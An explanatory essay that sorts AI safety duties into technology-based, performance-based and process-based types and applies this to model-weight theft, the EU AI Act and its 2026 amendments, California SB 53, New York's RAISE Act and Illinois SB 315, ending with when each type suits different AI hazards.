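# Technology-based, performance-based and process-based obligations in AI safety regulation

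## The three types of obligation

A legal duty to make something safe can take one of three forms. A technology-based obligation requires a firm to use, or not to use, a specified device, design or method. A performance-based obligation requires the firm to achieve or avoid a specified result, but lets it choose how. A process-based obligation requires the firm to identify its own risks, plan for them and take required steps to manage them. Governments have long used all three in fields such as food, chemicals and motor vehicles. They now face the same choice for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

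### One hazard, three duties

One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computation and data; reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights does not have to do this training. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND priced running it at less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

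Someone who steals a model's weights can also bypass the developer's safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos explained that a company running a model on its own machines can stop people from doing certain things with it, but users who have the weights can bypass those safeguards. He was speaking of models whose makers publish the weights on purpose, and a thief gets the same files.

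Suppose a legislature wants to prevent such thefts. It could write the duty in any of these ways (the wording is invented):

> 1. A developer must keep every copy of the weights on dedicated devices, in a data centre that is guarded or locked at all times, and must let staff access them only through a software interface that hinders copying.
>
> 2. A developer must keep the weights in a system secure enough that an independent team of expert attackers, with access to the system's design and code, fails to extract them in sixty days.
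>
> 3. A developer must identify who might try to steal the weights and how, write and carry out a plan against those threats, and revise the plan every year and after any serious incident.

Draft 1 is technology-based, draft 2 is performance-based and draft 3 is process-based. A developer that installs everything draft 1 requires has complied even if its weights are stolen. Under draft 2, it complies as long as attackers fail to steal the weights, even if it leaves its doors unlocked. Draft 3 lets the developer choose its own security measures, but it violates the obligation if it overlooks an obvious threat, ignores its plan or lets the plan go out of date.

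Much of the substance of these drafts comes from a RAND document written as benchmarks for companies, not as a statute. It describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Each level also has a list of measures that experts thought would achieve it. The level 3 list includes physical guards and restricted interfaces, attack exercises by an elite outside team, and a register of risks. A legislator could therefore take any of the three types of duty from this document.

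### Planning, acting and output

Until the early 2000s, scholars mostly treated regulatory design as a choice between prescribing technologies and prescribing results. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) added a third option, prescribing management processes, and tied each option to a stage of a firm's work: planning, acting or output. Output here includes social outputs, such as clean or dirty air and healthy or injured workers, as well as the goods a firm sells. Regulation exists because firms tend to produce too few good social outputs and too many bad ones.

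All regulation ultimately aims to change social outputs, but the three types intervene at different stages. Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage by specifying the technologies a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage by specifying social outputs the firm must attain or avoid. The third type, which Coglianese and Lazer named management-based regulation, intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to produce a plan that meets general criteria, with elements such as identifying and reducing hazards, monitoring, training staff and correcting problems.

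In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture introduced a process-based obligation by requiring meat and poultry firms to follow a routine called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A firm lists the hazards at each stage of production and finds the points where it can remove or reduce them. It sets a limit for each point, decides how and how often to check that limit, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. The regulation requires these steps, but each firm chooses its own limits and equipment. A rule requiring a particular oven would have been technology-based, and a cap on bacteria in the finished product would have been performance-based.

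Process-based duties start with planning, and some require nothing more. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study that use, draw up a plan for reducing it and have an authorised planner certify the plan. As Coglianese and Lazer point out, the state does not require firms to follow their plans. The federal rule on hazardous chemical processes goes further and requires firms to make sure that staff carry out the procedures. In draft 3, the words "and carry out" impose a similar requirement. Without them, a developer could comply by writing a plan that it never used.

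At the output stage, a performance-based duty often specifies a measurable proxy for the harm. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a consumer product that must pass a safety test. Draft 2 also uses a proxy, since it requires the developer to achieve a good result against hired attackers when the public's concern is theft.

### What the regulator and the firm must know

To write draft 1 well, a regulator has to know which controls will stop thieves at every developer the rule covers, for as long as the rule is in force. RAND's interviews with 32 experts suggest that this knowledge was incomplete in 2024. The experts largely agreed on the right measures for the two lowest security levels, but they disagreed about the two highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the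 most capable states. A legislature that had written the measures for the two highest levels into law would have been taking a side in that dispute.

The right method also depends on what the firm is protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels from weights to know-how, the techniques and design ideas that make AI systems better. A company can gather its weights on secured servers, but its know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a rule that specifies where to store it and how to lock it up would cover much less of it.

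A mistaken prescription can completely fail to address the harm. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article on AI regulation by Coglianese and Crum, gives the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postal codes that correlate with race, and a blunt ban may even make it harder for developers to find and correct the problem.

To impose a performance-based duty, a regulator needs a result that it can specify and measure, but it needs no view on locks or interfaces. Coglianese and Lazer accept a well-correlated proxy in place of direct measurement. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. For weight theft, however, finding a proxy is most of the difficulty. Thieves conceal what they do, and a year without a known theft may show only that nobody noticed or nobody tried. If the regulator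 measures resistance to attack instead, it has to know which attack to specify, because a system that holds off a criminal gang may not hold off an intelligence agency.

A regulator can impose a process-based duty without knowing the right method or being able to measure the result. It must still understand its objective in general terms and know enough about good risk management to set criteria for a plan and to tell a serious plan from a superficial one. That is a lot to know, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is an ambiguous standard.

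The firm must find out whatever the regulator does not know. Under draft 1, the developer only needs to follow instructions. Under draft 2, it has to discover how to reach the result, and under draft 3, it must first discover what the threats are. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms can usually learn such things more cheaply than governments. They add that firms lack the motive to pay for safety that mainly benefits others, or to reveal what they know. A process-based duty therefore gives the work to the party with better information but weaker incentives, which is a large part of why such duties are hard to draft.

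### The many names of process-based regulation

This third type goes by half a dozen names. Coglianese and Lazer call it "management-based regulation" and list "enforced self-regulation", "mandated self-regulation", "reflexive", "process-based" and "systems-based" as earlier scholars' names for something similar. They chose their term to cover the whole range of processes, systems and internal practices that a government can require of a firm. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Starobin, 2020) similarly describes it as a requirement to carry out management activities, such as planning and analysis, directed at a particular problem.

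The labels differ mainly in emphasis. "Enforced self-regulation" emphasises that the firm writes its own detailed rules and the state holds it to them. "Management-based" emphasises managers' analysis and planning, and "process-based" emphasises the required sequence of steps. A drafter can treat the three as near-synonyms, although a particular scheme may contain more of one element than another. The article *It runs in the family* groups several of these labels with "meta-regulation" and "principles-based regulation" as one family, "process-oriented regulation". According to the article, organisations under all of these approaches adapt regulation to their own circumstances and remain accountable for their systems of self-regulation.

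The label "performance-based" is more troublesome, because some people also use it for process-based duties. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) treats this usage as a mistake. The two types are easy to confuse because both leave the choice of equipment to the firm, but a process-based duty does not specify a result that the firm must achieve.

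### Means or ends, micro or macro

To clear up such confusion, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and engineering, proposed a different classification in 2018. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* combines two distinctions. A regulation can command a means (an action) or an end (an outcome). It can also operate at the micro level, on one contributor to a problem, or at the macro level, on the problem as a whole. Applied to weight theft, the four combinations look like this:

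| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Store the weights only on dedicated devices | Withstand a specified attack on the weight store |
| Macro | Assess every route to theft, plan against it and keep the plan current | Do not let anyone steal the weights |

Technology-based duties are micro-means and process-based duties are macro-means. Performance-based duties are mostly micro-ends. The three types fit the last category, macro-ends, less neatly. The committee placed liability for accidents there, along with general duties such as US employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. It also described fuel-economy rules, which set an average for a carmaker's whole fleet, as macro-level regulation, although most people would call such a numerical target performance-based.

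The grid is most useful for showing that process-based duties are commands about means. Firms under these duties often hear that the regime is flexible and not "prescriptive". The committee considered the duties prescriptive because they dictate how a firm must manage itself. The firm may not substitute some other activity, however safe its operations already are.

The distinction between means and ends also applies to testing duties, and a statute might put all three types under the heading "testing". These duties matter a great deal for AI because so much of its safety work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The committee classed a duty to inspect equipment at set intervals as micro-means. By the same reasoning, a duty to run a named evaluation before release, regardless of the model's score, is technology-based. If the law sets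 a score that the model must reach, the duty is performance-based. If the developer must decide which evaluations its risks call for and act on the results, the duty is process-based.

### What the three types leave open

Each type of obligation can be written as a broad principle or a specific rule. "Use suitable encryption" and "use this encryption standard" are both technology-based. "Manage the risk of theft responsibly" is process-based, and so is a page of required headings with a deadline for each. *It runs in the family* treats principles-based regulation as related to process-based regulation. The two are similar in practice because a firm facing a broad principle has to work out what the principle requires, which takes some of the same analysis and planning as a process-based obligation. But the principle alone does not oblige the firm to do that work in any particular way or to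 keep a record of it.

Disclosure duties are harder to classify because their type depends on their purpose. If the aim is to inform the public, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as the goal, which the regulator can pursue by prescribing the form of a label or by requiring that people end up informed. If the aim is to make managers confront the harm their firm does, they regard disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation. Legislators may want both, so the purpose will not always determine the type. A more practical test is what the firm must do besides publish. For example, a safety framework is a developer's written plan for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A duty to publish one is only a disclosure duty unless the law also governs what the plan contains or whether the developer follows it. A law can also require planning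 without disclosure, as in Massachusetts, where firms' plans for reducing toxic chemicals stay confidential.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. It determines only who has the duty, so it is not a performance standard, though it can look like one because it is a number. Chemical regulation has long used thresholds in this way. Under US law, firms that hold more than a specified quantity of certain dangerous substances must carry out process safety management, but they may keep their stock as long as they do the required analysis and planning. A law that forbade training runs above a certain size would instead be technology-based, because the number would define the duty itself, which would be a restriction on method.

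Liability after harm resembles a performance-based duty more closely, because it also concerns results and leaves the means open. It can lead to the same conduct as a direct command. The National Academies' committee gives the example of cleaners putting out wet-floor signs to prevent a fall. But a developer breaches draft 2 by failing the attack test, even if no thief has tried yet, whereas liability arises only after a theft has caused harm. Until then, the committee said, firms may take too little care because they may not believe an accident will happen to them, because bankruptcy and insurance limit what they would pay, or because misconduct may earn them more than the penalty costs. It added that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

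## Sorting the duties in current AI laws

Statutes do not label their duties by type, and a single article may contain more than one type. A reader can usually classify a clause by asking what fact would prove a breach. The duty is technology-based if the proof is a missing or forbidden device, design or method; performance-based if it is a result that misses a limit; and process-based if it is a step, plan or record that is missing or that the firm did not follow. In the weight-theft example, a government lawyer could prove a breach of draft 1 with a photograph of an unguarded data centre, of draft 2 with the attack team's report, and of draft 3 with a plan that nobody had revised for three years.

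A small change in a law's wording can change what an official must prove to show a breach. Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. An official could at least have argued a breach by showing that the staff knew too little. The amended article, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires companies to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and adds that they need not guarantee any specific level. Staff ignorance is now very weak evidence of a breach, and the official would have to show that the company took no suitable measures. The amendment therefore turned a partly performance-based duty into a process-based one.

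### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate duties for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Its most detailed duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These are systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems used as safety components of regulated products. A frontier developer has these duties only if one of its own products is classed as high-risk. Amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

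Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, evaluate them, adopt measures against them and test the product. A missing or neglected step would prove a breach, so the duty is process-based. The tests must use metrics and thresholds, but the provider sets these itself beforehand. An inspector can therefore object that a threshold is absent or indefensible, but cannot point to a legal limit that the system missed.

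Article 10, which requires providers to train and test high-risk systems on data that meets certain quality criteria, is harder to sort. Some of these criteria concern work the provider must do, such as examining the data for possible bias, and are process-based. Others concern the data itself, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. "Technology-based" is the closer label for these, because they regulate what goes into the system rather than the results it produces. A provider that uses unrepresentative data breaches the article even if the system's decisions turn out to be fair. One could also call these criteria a performance standard for data, since a bad data set would be enough to prove a breach.

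The new Article 4a is easier to classify. It lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if they cannot do so with other data, on conditions that include pseudonymisation, access controls and deletion once the bias is corrected. These conditions are largely technology-based, and a database containing real names would be good evidence of a breach. The article also avoids a blunt ban on racial variables, which Coglianese and Crum criticised because it can make discrimination harder to find.

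Another amendment kept a duty process-based but reduced how much of the process the state prescribes. Providers must have a plan for monitoring a high-risk system after they put it on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was going to impose a template for that plan, but the amendment removed its power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation.

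The duties in Articles 9, 10 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to the Council of the EU text.

### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The lack of standards matters most for Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This duty is performance-based, because poor enough performance is itself a breach, but the article sets no numerical threshold. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants, neither its maker nor an inspector can tell from Article 15 alone whether that is too many.

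The limit has to come from somewhere else, and a technical standard could supply it. The provider also sets one indirectly, because it must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If it declares 96% and the system achieves 85%, the inspector can measure the shortfall, but only against the provider's own figure.

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. They divided the checks into controls, which concern governance, documents and safeguards, and tests, which concern how a system behaves. Five of their seven checks for Article 15 are tests, but several of these cover only whether testing was done. For example, one check is whether the developer conducts adversarial testing. As worded, a developer would pass it even if the system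 did badly in those tests. One of the controls is technology-based because it requires backup components that keep the system working after a failure.

The one check listed under accuracy compares the system's stated confidence with its actual performance. A system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence would score perfectly on this check. None of the seven checks has a pass mark. Buscemi and colleagues did not intend their list to be exhaustive or prescriptive, and a better one may follow. But it shows that when nobody has set the required performance, the easiest breach to prove is a missing test or a poor justification for the level the provider chose, so a performance-based duty works much like a process-based one. A drafter who writes "appropriate" should therefore also say who will decide what is appropriate, and by when.

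### A ban on a practice

Only some bans are technology-based. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. An authority can prove a breach by showing that the scraping took place, whatever happens to the database afterwards. Under the same article's ban on manipulative techniques, an authority must show that a company used such a technique, that the technique distorted people's behaviour or was meant to, and that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

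The bans that the EU added in July 2026 are harder still. From 2 December 2026 they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaches them if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. Otherwise, the authority must prove both that the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that a user can obtain without significant technical modification, and that the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

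A tester who obtains one forbidden image from an image generator sold to advertisers, after extensively rewriting the software, has not proved a breach. Obtaining such images repeatedly with ordinary requests provides half of the proof needed. For the other half, the authority must examine the generator's filters and find out what the company did when users reported abuse.

The ban is technology-based for an app built to undress people in photographs, because the law forbids that kind of product. It is closer to performance-based for the advertisers' generator, because the developer complies without any safeguards if the system cannot foreseeably and reproducibly produce the forbidden material. If the system can produce it, compliance depends on the quality of the safeguards and on how the company handles reports. A careful developer would therefore keep records of its own attempts to make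 the system produce the material, as well as its safeguards and corrections.

A business that uses someone else's system breaches the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act contains its main safety duties for frontier developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

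Most of these duties are process-based, because a missing evaluation, assessment or report would prove a breach. If a standard required one specific evaluation, the duty to evaluate would become technology-based. The duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity is performance-based but sets no numerical threshold, like the duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy. Theft of the model weights by an amateur would be strong evidence that security was inadequate, while theft by an intelligence agency would be much weaker evidence.

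The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives these duties more detail. Developers that sign its Safety and Security chapter make process-based commitments to write a safety framework, analyse systemic risks, judge by their own predefined criteria whether those risks are acceptable, and report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. The chapter also lists particular security measures, but a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so this part is not strictly technology-based.

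Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act. According to the Council of the EU text, such codes have "limited legal effect" and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but an official who wants to fine them must still prove that they breached the Act.

The AI Office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a frontier developer's chatbot. For these systems, it can inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system, so it can check results as well as plans. If a company resists, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

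### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) reported. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

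SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds define which risks the developer must manage. Under the sorting test, they are not a performance limit, because a developer whose model contributed to 60 deaths would not breach SB 53 through the deaths alone. It would be in breach if it failed to report the incident within 15 days or had ignored its own safety framework.

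The developer's main duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. A breach of any of these duties can be proved by showing that a document is missing or that the developer ignored a commitment.

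The words "comply with" can give legal force to other types of duty. A developer might promise in its framework to store weights only on dedicated devices (a technology-based rule), or not to release any model that exceeds a certain score on a weapons test (a performance-based rule). California did not write these rules, but it can penalise the developer for breaking them. Scholars call this enforced self-regulation. However, if a developer promises less, the state has fewer commitments to enforce, and the developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

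SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This ban doesn't fit well into any of the three types. In practice, it protects the records that the other duties depend on.

The penalty clause best shows what kind of law this is. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. No penalty depends on how dangerous a model is. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not name these developers.

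New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same ten subjects, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them and to report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the 2026 amendment, these maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

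The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was close to a performance-based duty, but it set no numerical limit on risk. The amended text from the New York State Senate contains no such ban among its safety duties.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of California's wording and adds a small technology-based rule requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The larger addition is an annual independent audit, which neither of the other two states requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois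 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it operates as intended. This changes how compliance is verified, but the duty remains process-based. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to decide whether the models are safe enough.

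### The duties side by side

For large companies, the EU fines below are whichever of the two amounts is higher. The Illinois penalties in the table come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

| Duty | Type | What the developer must produce | What the regulator can inspect | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5: banned practices | Technology-based; the new image bans are partly performance-based | No set document; evidence of safeguards helps | The system, its safeguards and company records | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 February 2025; new bans 2 December 2026 |
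| AI Act, Article 9: risk management | Process-based | A documented, continuing risk management system | Technical file and test records | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| AI Act, Article 10: data | Technology-based and process-based | Suitable data sets and records of how it checked them | The data and the records | As Article 9 | As Article 9 |
| AI Act, Article 15: accuracy, robustness, security | Performance-based, without a number | A system that performs well enough, with its accuracy declared | The system, test results and declared figures | As Article 9 | As Article 9 |
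| AI Act, Article 55: models with systemic risk | Mostly process-based | Evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | Documents and the model | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Mostly process-based | Safety framework and model reports | The framework and reports | None of its own | On signing |
| California SB 53 | Process-based | Framework, model reports, risk summaries, incident reports | Published documents and confidential reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
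| New York RAISE Act | Process-based | As California, plus an ownership statement | Published documents and filed reports | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Process-based | As New York, plus an annual audit report | As New York, plus the audit report with permitted redactions | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 (incidents, ownership statement); 1 January 2028 (framework, audit) |

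The duties on frontier developers are mainly process-based. The chief exceptions are the EU's bans, its requirement of adequate security and its separate duty to mark AI-generated content. None of these laws sets a numerical pass mark for a frontier model, though China sets one for some AI services. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across the AI Act, data protection law and UK rules for online platforms and financial services. All four rely mainly on companies to identify risks, adopt safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. The paper warned that this approach depends on foreseeing what can go wrong, which is harder when AI systems choose their own means to a goal.

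The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while the maximum penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million or less. A state could penalize several violations, but it would need 600 of them at $1 million each to reach $600 million.

### Proposals and promises

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches to checking developers. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so developers would not have breached any duty by going without it. The private bodies' own rules could have been technology-based, performance-based or process-based. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. An auditor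 who failed to enrol would have been in breach, but AI developers would have had no new safety duty. Both bills should be treated as proposals unless California's legislative record shows that the governor signed them.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These commitments are process-based, and a company without an auditor or committee would clearly have broken them. The accord carries no penalty for that, but if a company copied the same commitments into its SB 53 framework, California could penalise it for breaking them.

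### Enforcement so far

Of these duties, only the EU's older bans, Article 55 and SB 53 were enforceable by early October 2026. No fine or government lawsuit against a frontier developer under any of them appears to be public. Outside groups have alleged breaches of SB 53, but only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts.

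The first official figures on incidents should come from California, whose Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature and governor every year from 1 January 2027. Its report will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers may learn how many there were but not which developers had them. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

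## Choosing a type of obligation

Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice between the three types to two questions. The first is whether the regulator can measure the outcome, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. The second is whether most of the regulated firms have similar operations at any given moment and use technology that tends to be stable over time.

Both questions are about cost. If research, monitoring and enforcement were free, any of the three types would work. For example, a government could list required equipment in endless detail and update the list whenever somebody invented something better. Real regulators have limited staff and money, so Coglianese and Lazer look for the type that achieves a given goal at the lowest total cost to the government and the firms.

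### The four combinations

| | Firms are alike and stable | Firms differ or change |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome is affordable to measure | Performance-based or technology-based | Performance-based |
| Outcome is too costly to measure | Technology-based | Process-based |

If the regulator can measure the outcome and the firms are alike, it can require either a result or a method. Coglianese and Lazer expect a required result to cost less in most cases, because each firm can choose the cheapest way to reach it or invent a new one. If the firms differ, a required method will suit some of them badly. A required result can still work, though one firm may have to spend far more than another to meet the same limit.

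If the regulator cannot measure the outcome but the firms are alike, it can find a method that works at one plant and require it at every plant. Inspectors then only need to check that each plant uses it.

The remaining combination is the hardest for a regulator, and Coglianese and Lazer think the case for a process-based duty is strongest there. Food safety is an example. US meat inspectors long relied on sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has been shipped. Food plants also vary widely. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote its rule for fruit juice, it noted that no two processors used the same source of ingredients or the same technique.

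The table is a starting point, and Coglianese and Lazer allow exceptions. Good management may sometimes prevent more harm than any available technology, even where firms are alike. A regulator can also ask the two questions about each part of a problem separately and get different answers.

### What the framework assumes

The framework assumes that the regulator understands its goal, even if it cannot measure progress towards it. For AI, that understanding is often doubtful. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* points out that voluntary guidelines call for algorithms to be "fair", "safe" and "explainable" without defining these words precisely enough to test. Even for safety, it asks how safe is safe enough. A legislature that has no answer can still impose a process-based duty, but it then leaves each firm to decide how much risk the public should bear.

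Coglianese and Lazer also assume that the regulator can make non-compliance costly, either by catching more violations or by punishing them more severely. Suppose a developer would save $5 million by skipping a safety study, the maximum penalty is $1 million and the chance of being caught is one in five. The expected penalty is at most $200,000, so a developer that cares only about money will skip the study, and choosing a better type of obligation will not fix this.

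### Four AI hazards

An AI-assisted car brake is the easiest case. The obligation should be performance-based, because a tester can measure how far a car travels before it stops and compare that distance across manufacturers, however different their software. Coglianese and Crum oppose uniform tests for AI in general, but they think it reasonable to expect an AI-assisted brake to pass the standard test for any braking system.

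The answer is less clear if the AI also decides when to brake. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. A test of stopping distance would not have revealed this fault. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan, a process-based remedy, might have led to more testing at night.

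The right type of obligation for preventing theft of model weights depends on who might steal them. Thefts are hard to count, but frontier developers are more alike than food plants because there are few of them and they all have the same kind of file to protect. A technology-based duty is therefore defensible for the basic measures on which RAND's experts largely agreed. A process-based duty is safer against the most capable states, where those experts disagreed. A performance-based duty, such as the sixty-day attack test in draft 2, is also possible if the test is a good enough proxy for theft, but that is hard to establish because real attackers work in secret.

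Regulating how a chatbot replies to users at risk of self-harm involves two separate problems. One is how it should reply when a user asks outright for instructions for self-harm. Coglianese and Crum call this a well-specified risk and suggest that a regulation might require a set response, such as details of a crisis hotline. This would be a technology-based obligation, and an inspector could check compliance by sending the chatbot requests for self-harm instructions.

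Other users never ask directly, and their distress may become apparent only over weeks of conversation. No set reply covers these cases, and the outcome is hard to measure. Coglianese and Crum describe a London coroner's finding that social media contributed to the death of a 14-year-old girl, but caution that the precise cause is difficult to establish in any single case. For these users, the answers to the two questions favor a process-based duty, which would require the company to look for signs of danger, respond to them and track what happens. It is debatable how much a regulator could add by testing simulated conversations.

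Help with building a biological weapon is the most disputed case. Successful attacks would be rare but could be catastrophic, so a regulator cannot wait to measure outcomes. The regulator can test what a model knows and whether it refuses dangerous requests, but it is much harder to estimate how much a model with a given test score raises the chance of an attack. Models and their safeguards also change within months. The framework therefore favours a process-based duty. Critics object that this leaves the developer to judge a risk that falls on everyone else, and some want a numerical limit on risk or government approval before release.

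### The argument from variety

Coglianese and Crum make a broader case for process-based duties, covering AI as a whole. They observe that every regulation generalises. A required design or test works for a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes, and they argue that AI is not such a class.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain in *Regulating Multifunctionality* why general-purpose models are especially hard to regulate in this way. The models differ in design, and small changes in training or data can alter how a model behaves. People also use the same model for very different purposes, each of which can bring its own risks. One study the paper cites found at least a hundred categories of use. For example, a model that invents court cases creates a different problem in a prison than in a law firm, because inmates representing themselves are less likely to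 notice.

A regulator that prescribed a safe design would have to foresee these uses, and even developers are often surprised by what their models can do. A regulator that required certain results would face a similar difficulty. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders. A regulator could set a maximum error rate for orders. But if the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill a customer, and the order test would not detect that danger. The regulator would have to find out about the new use and then create a test for it.

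Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation is "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" this variety. The law does not have to list every use and risk, because it requires the developer to look for them. They make an exception for narrow uses. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a tool that only checks legal citations, a regulator can again define good performance and test for it. The set reply about self-harm is another exception. They would add such rules to a process-based duty rather than replace the duty with them.

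The argument is weaker for frontier developers than for AI as a whole. The US rule on hazardous chemical processes covers more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to wastewater plants. The frontier AI laws cover far fewer companies, which do broadly similar work. A regulator could study each of them closely, so differences between firms are not a strong reason to avoid prescribing methods or results. Coglianese and Crum can reply that most of the variety is in how people use each model, so a regulator would face it even with a single developer. That reply is convincing for a hazard such as bad advice, which depends on who is asking and why, but much less convincing for weight theft, because a developer can secure its weights in the same way whatever its customers do with the model.

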